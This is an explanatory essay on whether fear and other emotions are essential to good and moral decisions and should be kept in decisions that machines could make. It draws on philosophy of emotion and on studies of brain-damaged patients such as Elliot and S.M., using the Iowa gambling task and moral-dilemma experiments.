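# Whether fear and other emotions are essential to human value and should be kept in decisions that machines could make

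## What the dispute is about

Emotions such as fear, anger and grief shape much of what people decide, and philosophers have argued since ancient Greece over whether that is good. For most of that time, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, thinkers studied emotion mainly because they saw it as a threat to reason, with David Hume in the eighteenth century as the notable exception. Opinion began to change after the philosopher Ronald de Sousa (1987) and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio (1994) separately argued that emotion is important to decision-making. The dispute is now also practical, because software can make some decisions that frightened people used to make, and some people think it should not make them.

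Suppose a house is on fire and a neighbour believes a child is still upstairs. The officer in charge has a minute or two to decide whether to send two firefighters up the staircase. She has seen a staircase give way before, and she is afraid. The fire service also owns a system that reads heat sensors and building plans, estimates the odds of a rescue and of a collapse, and orders the crew in or out, all without feeling anything. The dispute is about whether the officer or the system should make the decision.

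People who answer "the officer" may have different reasons. Some think her fear alerts her to something about the staircase that the sensors miss. Others think nobody can weigh a child's life against the lives of two firefighters without some feeling for what each loss would mean, or that such a decision should never be left to a machine to which nothing matters. People who answer "the system" may be thinking of her shaking hands, or of the family in the next street, who will get a different officer whose memories might lead to a different decision. An experiment on accuracy would be relevant to only some of these reasons.

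### What an emotion is

An emotion is a short-lived response to something that a person takes to matter, and it usually combines an appraisal, a bodily change, a feeling and a push to act. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018), a hiker who meets a grizzly bear takes it to be dangerous, her heart rate and blood pressure rise, she has an unpleasant feeling, and she tends to flee. Her face also changes, and her attention narrows to the bear. Fear is the emotion people have when they take something to be a danger to themselves or to what they care about, so it includes the officer's fear for her crew as well as any fear for herself. "Affect" is a broader term for the good or bad feeling-tone of any experience, even one that isn't part of a full emotion.

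Theorists mostly agree on this list but disagree about which item is the emotion itself. According to judgment theories, fearing the bear means judging that it is dangerous. According to feeling theories, fear is a kind of experience, distinguished from other experiences by how it feels. According to the psychologist William James's bodily theory, fear is the awareness of one's own racing heart and trembling limbs, which oddly implies that people are afraid because they tremble.

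Each of these views has a well-known difficulty. Many people judge that flying is safe and still fear it, which is hard to explain if fear is a judgment. People also give reasons for being afraid, but a bare feeling, like the taste of chocolate, doesn't seem to be something they could justify. The physiologist Walter Cannon argued against James that the visceral reactions in fear and anger are too alike to tell the two apart, and later research has not fully settled the point.

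The choice of theory affects what it means to call the fire service's system unafraid. If fear were only a judgment of danger, the system would come close to having it whenever it computed a high chance of collapse. Under the bodily theory, it would need a body or something that served the same function, and under the feeling theory, it would need to have an experience. The claim that the system "feels nothing" concerns only experience, so the system might still do some of the other things that fear does.

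### Three ways to judge a fear

"You shouldn't be afraid" can mean at least three things. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, sorts them into fittingness, expedience and virtue. A fear is fitting if the thing feared is dangerous, and expedient if having it serves the person's ends. It may also be morally right or wrong to have, whatever its accuracy or effects.

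One case shows how far these can separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who panics in a burning house, ignores the firefighter's directions, makes for the closest door and dies, because that door leads to the only part of the house without an exit. His fear fits, since the house is on fire. It is also disastrous: the end at which it aims, safety, is the right one, and the means are hopeless. Add to the story that he pushed past his elderly mother on the way, with no thought for anyone's danger except his own. Many people would then say that he ought not to have felt as he did, or ought to have been afraid for her too. Now move the exit, so that the closest door opens onto the garden. The panic saves his life, and the moral complaint against it stands. Or suppose that there was no fire and a faulty alarm set him running. His fear no longer fits anything, although he had good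 evidence for it. (Philosophers call a fear of that last kind warranted, and the distinction will matter whenever someone compares a person's fear with what the person could have known.)

The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call it the moralistic fallacy to infer that an emotion does not fit its object because it would be wrong to feel it. According to a review of their book *Rational Sentimentalism* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, it follows that virtuous people will not fear everything fearsome. A firefighter's calm on a burning staircase, for example, is not evidence that the staircase is safe. In ordinary life, an emotion can also be fitting without being useful. *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety* argues that people face enough real threats to make a great deal of anxiety fitting, but that they have prudential reasons not to feel it.

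Much of the case for taking decisions away from frightened people depends on the difference between an emotion being fitting and being useful. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, writing about anger, calls this kind of argument a counterproductivity critique. The critic grants that the emotion is fitting but says that it does harm, and treats the harm as decisive. Ferguson lists the possible replies, which are to deny the harm, to point to some other end that the emotion serves, or to deny that usefulness should outweigh fit. The officer's defenders have used all three, sometimes together, although experiments can test only the first.

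Ferguson thinks some demands for fear go beyond the three standards. He gives the example of the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held in 1979 that people have a duty to make themselves afraid for future generations. Ferguson interprets this as a duty to do an imaginative exercise that may change what one feels. That reading seems the most defensible, since nobody can be afraid at will.

### Five claims and one argument

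The view that emotion is essential and that machines should not displace it contains five separate claims.

The claim that good decisions need emotion is a claim about performance, namely that choices get worse without it. This may be true only of humans, because of how they are built, or of any decision-maker. Studies of people with brain damage can test the first possibility but could not establish the second.

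The claim that moral judgment needs emotion is narrower. It belongs to sentimentalism, the family of views that moral judgment, or value itself, depends on emotion. Rationalists hold instead that reasoning alone can produce moral judgment. Immanuel Kant is the usual example, though Prégent (2026) argues in *Emotional privacy* that even Kant had to accept that agents need a feeling of respect for the moral law before they can act on it.

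The claim that value depends on emotion is about what makes anything good or bad. On one prominent account, which the Open Encyclopedia describes, to be good is to be a fitting object of positive emotions. Someone could accept this and still want the calmest available party to make every urgent decision, since a theory of what goodness is does not determine who is best at securing it.

Another claim is that a good life contains emotion. Dub's *Emotions* notes that people often hear that a life without emotion would have no meaning. On this view, emotion has final value (it is worth having for its own sake) as well as instrumental value (it is worth having for what it brings about). But theories of well-being tend to praise a favourable balance of joy, hope and pride over their opposites, and fear is one of those opposites. An argument for the value of emotion in general may therefore fail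 to show that fear is valuable.

The last claim is that people should keep certain decisions because they can feel. It is an objection to purely machine decision-making, in which an automated system settles what is done and no person judges the case before the decision takes effect. The definition doesn't cover a fire service system that only makes recommendations, provided the officer makes up her own mind and doesn't just press "approve" without looking, even if she is officially the one who decides. A committee that chose the system's rules has not judged the case either, because it considered a type of case and not this particular staircase.

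Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Emotion has worth, because good decisions need it, or moral judgment needs it, or value depends on it, or a good life contains it.
2. People have emotions, and the automated systems that might replace them do not.
3. Under purely machine decision-making, no person judges the case, so nobody's emotion about the case bears on the outcome.
4. Therefore people should keep certain decisions.

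Even if emotions are essential to human value, it does not follow that they should be kept in decisions that machines could make. Music may also be part of a good life, but that is no reason to have musicians set insulin doses. An officer who fears for a child can still feel that fear while a machine gives the order, so she keeps whatever value it has in her life. The argument needs another premise linking the value of emotion to who decides, such as that for certain decisions this value is lost unless the decider can feel emotion, and that the loss outweighs any benefit of using a machine.

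Different parts of step 1 might support such a premise. If the claim is that emotion improves decisions, the link is direct, but it holds only as long as deciders who feel do better than the available systems. A moral version says that the child's parents are owed a decider who can grasp what losing a child means, even if that decider is somewhat less accurate. Another version concerns responsibility. Some philosophers hold that to be responsible is to be a fitting target of emotions such as resentment, and it is hard to see how resentment could fit a system that feels nothing. But this may show only that some person must answer for the system, not that a person must make each decision.

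### The case on the other side

Opponents regard emotion as a shortcut. On the evolutionary version of their view, fear, anger and disgust spread because they helped human ancestors respond quickly to predators, rivals and bad food. The Open Encyclopedia describes emotional action as impulsive and somewhat shortsighted, with a preference for acting sooner and a tendency to draw on limited and biased information. Fear that helps someone escape a predator can mislead a passenger on an aeroplane. Psychologists dispute how much of human emotion evolved this way, but the objection does not depend on evolution, since a fear learned from one bad experience can also mislead.

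The idea that people judge more clearly without emotion runs from the Stoics through Kant, and O'Leary's *Reason and Emotion in the Moral Life* also finds it in characters from *Star Trek*. Its modern form is more exact and harder to dismiss. If a fire officer holds her crew back because she remembers a collapse, and the staircase would have held, a child may die as a result. If a machine made that mistake even slightly less often, more people would survive over thousands of fires, and insisting on a decision-maker with emotions would mean accepting those additional deaths.

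The case against fear also rests on fairness, since some people provoke more fear than others for the same behavior. Emerick's *Oppressive Fear* discusses cases adapted from the news, including a white woman who calls the police on a Black birdwatcher after he asks her to leash her dog, and a homeowner who shoots at people who have come to the wrong door. On this view, a system that applied the same rule to every caller would treat people more equally. But Emerick adds that the people in such cases may not have been afraid at all, and may cite fear because others accept it as an excuse. If so, removing fear would leave the unequal treatment in place. A system trained on frightened people's past decisions could also reproduce that unequal treatment without feeling anything.

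The case against keeping emotion in these decisions is also incomplete, because evidence that emotion can lead people to decide badly doesn't show that decisions made without it are better. The claims that machines would save lives and treat people more equally are predictions about how a particular system compares with particular people, and they can be true for some kinds of decision but not others.

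### What "removing emotion" can mean

Both sides talk about taking emotion out of decisions, and the phrase covers four quite different proposals.

Correcting an emotion means changing it until it fits the situation. A parent does this when she shows a child that there is no monster under the bed, and the fire service does it when it teaches officers which staircases tend to fail. The child loses a groundless fear, and the officers' fear becomes more accurate. Emerick points out that people can rarely correct an emotion simply by deciding to, though they can work at it over months through therapy or by choosing where to direct their attention. People who value emotion have no reason to object to correction itself, and if they want fear to guide decisions, they have every reason to want it accurate.

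Someone who overrules an emotion still feels it but acts against it. A visitor steps onto a glass platform over a canyon, still afraid, because she judges that it will hold. The officer might decide to follow a written protocol that orders the crew in, even though she is afraid and badly wants them out.

Delegating a decision to a calmer colleague at headquarters would keep a frightened officer's fear out of the order, just as delegating it to a machine would. Many complaints about frightened deciders are arguments for distance or a second opinion, and leaving decisions entirely to machines requires a further argument that the machine is preferable to the colleague. Delegation doesn't remove anyone's capacity to feel, at least at first. Whether people would continue to feel fear if it no longer guided their decisions is a separate, empirical question.

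The most drastic of the four proposals is to alter people, for instance with a drug or an operation, so that they no longer feel the emotion. It is the only one that directly removes what is worth having according to the good-life claim. It also need not involve machines. A fire service could give its officers a pill that abolished fear and still leave every decision to them. Anyone who objected to the pill would need a different objection from the one they raise against the system.

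## How people decide when emotion is impaired

Brain damage has occasionally left people with much less emotion, including fear, but with their intelligence intact. Their cases are the most direct evidence on whether good decisions need emotion. If emotion is necessary, these people should choose badly. Some do, but in one experiment similar patients made more money than healthy participants.

### Elliot

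The best-known case is Damasio's patient Elliot, who appears in scientific papers as E.V.R. He lost the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides, along with some related tissue, because of a brain tumour. This cortex lies low in the front of the brain, above the eye sockets, and links emotional signals to choice. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, report that Elliot afterwards could not plan ahead, chose unsuitable friends, business partners and activities, and had trouble making decisions, especially personal and social ones. He often acted against his own interests and didn't learn from the results.

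Standard tests found almost nothing wrong with him. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) reports that he had a perfect score on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which requires a person to work out an unstated sorting rule and drop it when the examiner changes it without warning. His working memory and general knowledge were intact, and he did not behave impulsively in the laboratory. When examiners described social problems and ethical dilemmas to him, he solved them about as well as anyone else, although patients with similar damage judge some moral dilemmas unusually, as a later section describes. He still went into business with unsuitable partners, though he could presumably have explained why people like them were a bad choice.

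In later tests, Elliot and patients like him had difficulty expressing emotion and experiencing feelings. Their bodies reacted abnormally to emotional material but normally to neutral material. Damasio suspected that the emotional loss was causing the bad decisions. But one injury can cause two separate problems, so he needed to explain how a lack of feeling could lead an intelligent man to choose the wrong friends.

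### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. A somatic marker is a bodily signal, learned from past outcomes, that marks an option as good or bad before the person reasons about it.

For example, years ago the fire officer from the first section sent a crew up a staircase that gave way. Her heart raced and her stomach turned over. Her brain then stored a link between that bodily state and the kind of situation that had produced it. On Damasio's account, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is central to such links. Tonight she considers sending two firefighters up a similar staircase, and the thought brings back a version of the old bodily state, which counts against the option before she has estimated any odds. She may drop the idea at once or look at it much harder. Either way, she can spend her two minutes comparing the few options that still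 seem promising.

The brain can simulate the bodily change it expects instead of producing it in full, which saves time. Damasio calls this the "as-if" loop. The signal can work without the person noticing it, but it is crude, so reasoning still has to make the detailed comparison. Damasio rejects accounts of decision-making that rely on conditioning alone or cognition alone, so his hypothesis is not advice to trust one's gut.

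If the hypothesis is right, Elliot should be able to decide when the options are few and the facts are clear, because he can still weigh costs and benefits. In an open-ended situation, he would have no way to narrow the options, so he should either deliberate endlessly or choose something that other people would have dismissed immediately. Dunn and colleagues describe both patterns as typical of damage like his.

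The as-if loop makes the theory harder to test. If an experimenter blocked signals from the body and people still chose well, a defender of the theory could reply that their brains had simulated the signals.

### The Iowa gambling task

Bechara and colleagues invented a card game, now known as the Iowa gambling task, to measure a problem that ordinary tests missed. The player gets a $2,000 loan in play money and tries to make as much profit as possible by drawing cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The game ends after 100 cards, but the player doesn't know that. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the payoffs card by card. Over ten cards, they add up to the following.

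| Deck | Pays per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net over ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350, totalling $1,250 | $250 loss |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | $250 loss |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | $250 gain |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | $250 gain |

A card from A or B therefore loses $25 on average, and a card from C or D gains $25. A hundred cards from the bad decks would lose $2,500, more than the loan. These averages are hard to work out during play. Bechara and colleagues asked some healthy people with superior memory and IQ to think aloud and keep track of the penalties as they played, and even they could not give net figures for the decks.

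The 1994 experiment compared 44 healthy adults with Elliot and a handful of patients with similar damage. The healthy players tried all four decks, were attracted to A and B at first, and gradually moved to C and D. Elliot and the patients with similar damage began the same way but kept going back to A and B. Nine patients with damage in other parts of the brain played like the healthy group, so brain damage in general did not explain the difference. Elliot played again a month later, a day after that, and once more after six months. He didn't improve, whereas healthy players who repeated the game did.

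The patients did react to losses. After a large penalty they avoided the deck for a few cards, as healthy players did, but then returned to it. They also did badly in a version where the better decks had heavier immediate penalties but still larger rewards later. Neither a craving for large rewards nor indifference to punishment would explain that result. Bechara and colleagues concluded that these patients were insensitive to future consequences of any kind, which they called "myopia" for the future.

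In two further experiments summarised by Dunn and colleagues, researchers looked for the markers themselves by measuring skin conductance, which rises with tiny increases in sweating and so gives a rough sign of emotional arousal. In 1996, they recorded seven patients and twelve healthy players. Both groups reacted after winning or losing money. As the game went on, the healthy players also began to react before drawing a card, and more strongly before drawing from a risky deck. The patients never developed that advance reaction.

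In 1997, Bechara and his colleagues periodically interrupted the game to ask ten healthy players and six patients what they thought was going on. The healthy players seemed to show the advance reaction, and to start favouring the good decks, before they could say anything useful about the decks. This finding made the theory famous. Three of the healthy players never worked out which decks were good but still played normally, while three of the patients did work it out and kept choosing badly.

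### What the players knew

The interpretation depended on the players being ignorant, which the experimenters had tested with two broad requests, to tell them everything about what was going on in the game and to say how they felt about it. A player with a tentative idea could easily have kept it to herself. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, ran the game again with 40 students. Half heard the original questions. The other half had to rate every deck, estimate what it paid and how often it lost, and name the deck they would choose if they had to keep to one for the rest of the game.

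The original questions reproduced the main 1997 results, but the detailed questions showed that players knew much more. From the first round of questions, after 20 cards, most players could identify one of the two decks with the best results so far. Nearly everyone who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice. Players knew the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. Maia and McClelland also pointed out that the 1997 data on the earliest stage of the game, before players had even a hunch, were not statistically significant.

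Maia and McClelland accept that these findings don't prove that conscious knowledge guided the choices, but they argue that unconscious bodily signals aren't needed to explain how healthy people play. Bechara and his colleagues (2005) objected that the new study had tested no patients and recorded no skin responses. They concluded that the hypothesis is about what comes between knowing something and acting on it, whether consciously or not. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, which had always allowed for conscious markers, but it does little to support the claim that bodily signals point to the better choice before people consciously know which it is.

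Decks A and B lose money, but their results also vary more from card to card, so the skin responses might reflect uncertainty rather than a sense that the decks are bad. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues in which the good decks had the wider swings. Players then reacted more strongly before drawing from the good decks, even though they clearly preferred them. The Iowa group answered that the reaction may have marked a good prospect in this game and a bad one in the original. That may be true, but players would then need another signal to distinguish the two kinds of reaction, and in 2004 nobody had measured one.

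The patients' choices may depend more on the order of the cards than on how they view the future. Deck B pays $100 repeatedly before its first penalty of $1,250, so it looks excellent at first, and patients might have trouble giving up something that used to pay. Maia and McClelland report that Fellows and Farah tested this by reshuffling the decks so that A and B lost their early advantage. Patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. In a simpler experiment by Rolls and colleagues, patients with damage in the same general area could say that the rewards had switched from one picture to another but still failed to change their behaviour. The worse patients were at adapting to such reversals, the more trouble they had in daily life. Elliot's perfect card-sorting score suggests that the difficulty is fairly specific, since he could drop a rule when it stopped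 being correct.

Maia and McClelland also object to the idea of myopia. The outcome of each draw arrives immediately, so even a player who cared only about the next card would have good reason to avoid a deck that loses $25 a card on average. This seems right, so "short-sighted" is at best a loose description of what the patients did.

In 2006, Dunn and colleagues found reasonable support for Damasio's account of which brain regions are involved, but little evidence that signals from the body cause good play rather than just accompany it. They concluded that the theory needed more support to remain tenable. A 2025 review, *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, still presents the theory beside a cognitive explanation of the game, and describes emotion as coming before explicit knowledge and contributing to it.

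The finding about patients is the best supported. People with this damage can often describe the better choice but then fail to make it, both in the card game and in their own lives. Emotion may well be part of what normally leads people to act on what they know, although difficulty adjusting when a good choice turns bad would produce a similar pattern. The evidence that the body gives advance warnings is much weaker. The fire officer's fear may therefore help her act on what she has learned about staircases, but the card game gives little reason to think that her fear reflects anything she couldn't have reported if asked the right questions.

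### A woman who did not fear snakes

Elliot's loss affected emotion broadly, so his case provides little evidence about fear in particular. The case of a patient known as S.M. provides more. A rare condition, Urbach–Wiethe disease, destroyed both of her amygdalae, small structures deep in the brain that help trigger fear. Her intelligence, memory and language are normal. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes attempts to frighten her.

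The researchers first took S.M. to a pet shop. She had told them for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them, but she went straight to the snakes, held one for more than three minutes, and asked 15 times if she could touch one of the larger ones, although an employee kept telling her they were dangerous. She also had to be stopped from touching a tarantula. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10, and said she was curious. At a haunted house, she led a group of strangers down the dark corridors, laughed at the actors who jumped out at her, and frightened one of them by poking him in the head. She rated her fear at zero, though she felt excited, as she does on a rollercoaster. Ten clips from frightening films also caused her little or no fear, but she said most people would probably find them scary, so she understood what fear was and when others would feel it.

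Other films made her laugh or cry out in disgust, and she reported feeling the matching emotions. For three months she also carried an electronic diary that prompted her at random moments to rate 50 words for emotions. Over 156 entries, she consistently gave the lowest possible rating to six of them: "afraid", "scared", "fearful", "nervous", "guilty" and "ashamed". The last two suggest that her loss may extend somewhat beyond fear.

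She has survived hold-ups at knifepoint and at gunpoint and a nearly fatal act of domestic violence, and she has received death threats more than once. Police reports support her account. She remembers feeling upset and angry at these times, but not afraid. Two psychologists who interviewed her without knowing about her condition considered her resilient, even heroic. Feinstein and colleagues think her fearlessness very probably contributed to the danger, because she has great difficulty noticing threats and learning to avoid them. But she also lives in a poor area with a lot of crime, and her history alone can't show how much danger she would have faced anyway. Her behaviour in the pet shop is easier to interpret, because she knew the animals could hurt her, and said so, but still reached for them.

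In a later experiment, S.M. did feel fear. In *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (2013), Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues had her and two other patients breathe air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which makes people feel they are suffocating. All three had panic attacks. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013), a single deep breath left the patients gasping and trying to tear off their masks, and they described the sensation as entirely new. One of the researchers, John Wemmie, had expected them not to panic, because he had found that the amygdala detects carbon dioxide in mice. The result fit better with the 2011 paper's prediction that the brainstem could set off panic about a problem inside the body without the amygdala.

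S.M. could therefore still feel fear, but sights and sounds no longer triggered it as they normally would. Some researchers now doubt that the amygdala produces fear at all. In the Martinos Center's *It's all in the eyes*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people do not need the amygdala to experience fear or recognise it in others, and that it probably helps them learn about threats and rewards. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* cites a patient with amygdala damage who expressed a normal range of emotions, and notes that about half of the reported patients recognise fear in others normally. A 2026 review, *The Amygdala and Politics*, still describes S.M.'s condition as a profound absence of fear, which is too strong given the carbon dioxide experiment.

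The practical lesson mostly holds despite this uncertainty about anatomy. S.M. could recognise some dangers without feeling afraid of them, and she approached them. Like Elliot, she did not always act on what she knew.

### A gamble that punished caution

Damasio also tells of a patient with ventromedial damage who was driving on an icy road. Other drivers braked in panic when they reached the ice, and skidded. The patient remembered that braking was a mistake, steered gently and drove on. *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005), by Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues, cites this story as a reason to think people with impaired emotion might sometimes decide better than others. The paper tested that idea, and its co-authors included Damasio and Bechara, whose group had made the opposite result famous.

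Each player received $20 and made 20 decisions. In every round the player could keep a dollar or invest it on the toss of a coin. Heads lost the dollar, and tails paid $2.50. The expected value of investing, meaning the average result over many tosses, is

0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $2.50 = $1.25.

Investing gains 25 cents more per round, on average, than keeping the dollar. A player who invests every time finishes with $25 on average, and has about a 13 per cent chance of finishing below $20, which happens only if she wins seven or fewer of the 20 tosses. Since the stakes were small and the experimenters provided the money, players had little practical reason not to invest.

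Shiv and colleagues studied 15 patients with damage to the amygdala, the orbitofrontal cortex (which overlaps the region Elliot lost) or areas that register the state of the body. They compared these patients with 19 healthy people and with seven patients whose damage was outside the brain's emotional circuits.

| Group | Rounds invested | Invested after a loss | Invested after a win | Average final sum |
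|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with impaired emotion | 83.7% | 85.2% | 84.0% | $25.70 |
| Healthy players | 57.6% | 40.5% | 61.7% | $22.80 |
| Other patients | 60.7% | 37.1% | 75.0% | $20.07 |

All three groups started by investing in most rounds. The healthy players and the other patients then became more cautious, especially after losing, while the patients with impaired emotion kept investing much as before. Those patients finished with more than the $25 that a player could expect from investing every time, so they must have been lucky, and this luck made the difference in winnings slightly larger. Given how often each group invested, the average result would have been about $24.20 for the patients with impaired emotion and $22.90 for the healthy players. The investment rates differ a great deal and are better evidence than the winnings.

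Shiv (2005) and two of the same colleagues reported a companion study of people dependent on drugs, who also tend to do poorly on the Iowa task. Bownds (2011) reports in *The dark side of emotion in decision making* that these participants also earned more from their investments than the healthy players.

All of the patients with impaired emotion in the coin game had already done badly on the Iowa task, so the same people lost at one game and won at the other, perhaps by doing much the same thing in both. Fear of repeating a bad experience protects people only when the experience has taught them something about the risk. In the Iowa task, the player doesn't know how the decks differ, so a $350 loss from deck A is a reason to think worse of that deck, and someone who becomes wary of it will usually end up with more money. In the coin game, the player knows the odds from the start, and losing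 one toss doesn't change the odds of the next. Someone who becomes wary after a loss gives up 25 cents on average each time she declines to invest.

Shiv and colleagues similarly distinguish ambiguity, where people don't know the odds, from risk, where they do. They leave open whether the brain handles the two differently. Most decisions outside a laboratory fall somewhere in between. The fire officer has some idea of how often staircases collapse but knows much less about this one. The last collapse she saw should make her more cautious if it happened in a similar building. It probably shouldn't if it was a freak accident in a different kind of building, but it may frighten her just as much.

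The study has two weaknesses as evidence against fear. It recorded people's choices but not their feelings, so the healthy players may have held back because of fear, disappointment, or a mistaken belief that a losing streak would continue. And since investing was always the better choice, its results can't separate good judgment from a general willingness to gamble. If tails had paid $1.50, each dollar invested would have returned 75 cents on average, and players who kept investing after every loss would have tended to lose money. The patients' record on the Iowa task suggests that they might well have kept investing anyway, although the experiment didn't test this.

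The advantage also did not carry over to ordinary life. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2005), Shiv warns that people with damage to the emotional parts of the brain typically lose their jobs and friends. The same article quotes Bechara's speculation that successful investors might be "functional psychopaths", who control their emotions better or feel them less strongly.

### From damaged brains to other decision-makers

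It is difficult to argue from these patients that good decisions in general need emotion, partly because brain damage rarely removes emotion alone. The damage in the 1994 group extended beyond the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and patients with damage to that area also have trouble adapting when rewards change. Two of the three amygdala patients in the investment study had severe memory problems, although leaving them out did not change the result. Bechara and colleagues considered in 1994 that Elliot might be unable to hold a future outcome in mind long enough to reason about it, which would be a failure of attention or memory. The Iowa game cannot easily separate these possibilities because a player needs to remember, adapt and care about the money to win.

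The other difficulty is that a brain that has always used emotion to act on what it knows may work badly without it, even if a surgeon could remove emotion cleanly. Similarly, a car with power steering becomes very hard to steer when the pump fails, often harder than a car that never had power steering. The brain's poor performance would tell us little about a decision-maker with a different design. The patients are therefore evidence about the human version of the claim, as the first section noted, but they don't test the universal version.

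The claim that good decisions always require emotion is false for the Iowa game. A short computer program could draw ten cards from each deck, calculate the four averages, and take all its remaining cards from C and D. It would break even over the first 40 cards and then make about $1,500 on the other 60. A defender of emotion could answer that the stored averages serve the same function as somatic markers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has similarly compared emotions with value functions, which are a learning system's estimates of how well things are likely to turn out. The defender's comparison may be fair, but it changes the claim to one that good decisions need some record of what has gone well or badly, and keeping such a record would not have to involve feeling.

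The program also has an advantage that Elliot lacked outside the laboratory, because the game scores every choice in dollars. Elliot's choice of friends came with no such score. For decisions like that, someone has to work out what counts as a good result before averaging past results can help, and studies of brain damage can't show how well a machine would do this.

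## Moral and legal judgment with and without sympathy

Damasio's patient Elliot could discuss an ethical dilemma sensibly and then choose a crooked business partner. If he still knew right from wrong, perhaps people need emotion to act on moral judgments but not to make them. Sentimentalists think this underestimates emotion, pointing out that Elliot had decades of ordinary emotional experience to draw on when he answered the examiners' questions, and that patients like him answer some moral questions differently from other people.

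### Hume, Kant and their successors

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume asks the reader to examine a wilful murder and find the vice in it. Reason can establish that the killer bought poison and that the victim drank it. Hume argues that the observer will not find the wrongness among such facts, and will find it only when he notices his own feeling of disapproval. But because people care more about a neighbour than about a distant stranger, Hume also thinks they must correct their feelings by imagining the case from a point of view that anyone could share.

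Modern sentimentalists disagree about whether emotions cause moral judgments or constitute them. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that a quick, emotionally coloured intuition usually causes the judgment, and that reasoning follows, mainly to persuade other people. His best-known example is a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception, and come to no harm. Many people condemn them, citing the risk of a disabled child or emotional damage. When the interviewer points out that the story rules out both, they often still say it was wrong but cannot say why. Critics reply that many people don't believe that nobody was harmed, in which case the reasons they gave may be their real ones.

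The philosopher Jesse Prinz goes further in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007). He argues that judging stealing to be wrong means having a lasting tendency to feel anger at thieves and guilt about one's own thefts. On this view, a person can make that judgment while calm, but a system with no capacity for emotion could not make moral judgments, even if its verdicts always matched those of a wise judge. Haidt's view doesn't have this consequence, because it describes how human beings happen to reach their judgments.

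Kant held that people can work out what morality requires by reasoning about whether everyone could act on the same principle. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a kind man whose grief has destroyed his sympathy for others, but who still helps them because he sees that he should. Kant thinks this help has a moral worth that the man's earlier help, given out of sympathy, lacked. In *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), the philosopher Joshua May uses evidence from psychology to defend a modern form of rationalism. He argues that people's moral judgments mostly follow from their beliefs about an act's consequences and the agent's intentions. On his view, emotion may draw attention to those facts or strengthen the judgment, but it does little else.

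May also denies that fast judgments must be emotional. People recognise a grammatical mistake immediately without feeling anything about it, and they could recognise a betrayal in the same way. Haidt's interviews can't settle this, because people would struggle just as much to give reasons for a judgment if it came from an unconscious inference as if it came from an emotion. A better test is to change the emotion and see whether the judgment changes.

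### Patients who would smother the baby

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) compared six people who had damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex with 12 healthy people and 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain. The six patients had weak bodily reactions to emotional pictures and showed little empathy, embarrassment or guilt. Everyone answered 50 yes-or-no questions about whether they would take a particular action.

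| Type of scenario | Number | Example | Patients compared with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not moral | 18 | Taking a train or a bus | No clear difference |
| Moral, with harm at a distance | 11 | Diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one | No clear difference |
| Moral, with direct harm and little to be said for it | 8 | Killing one's unwanted newborn baby | No clear difference |
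| Moral, with direct harm that would save more people | 13 | Smothering one's baby so that its crying doesn't lead soldiers to a hiding place | Patients said yes more often |

The difference was therefore limited to one type of case. The patients rejected killing for convenience, as everyone else did, so they could still make moral judgments with weakened emotion. That is hard to reconcile with the view that every moral judgment requires a strong feeling at the time. Prinz can reply that the patients' emotions were reduced, not absent, and that they had learned their moral rules before the injury. Some evidence supports him. In 1999, Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. They behaved badly and also reasoned poorly about social and moral problems.

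The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene explains the pattern with a dual-process theory. He thinks that the idea of hurting someone with your own hands sets off a fast, automatic emotional alarm, while a slower, more deliberate process counts the lives at stake. The two conflict in the case of the crying baby. The alarm is weak in the patients, so they usually decide by the count. Killing an unwanted newborn saves nobody, so even someone with no alarm has a reason to reject it. Diverting a trolley with a switch causes little alarm in anyone. In support of the theory, Greene and colleagues (2008) reported that a second mental task slowed people down when they approved of sacrificing one person for several, but not when they refused.

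The theory fits less well when money is involved. Koenigs and Tranel (2007) had patients with the same kind of damage play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if it is rejected. The patients rejected unfair offers more often than healthy players did, as if they were angrier. The damage therefore seems to weaken some emotional responses, perhaps including horror at harming someone, and to leave others poorly controlled.

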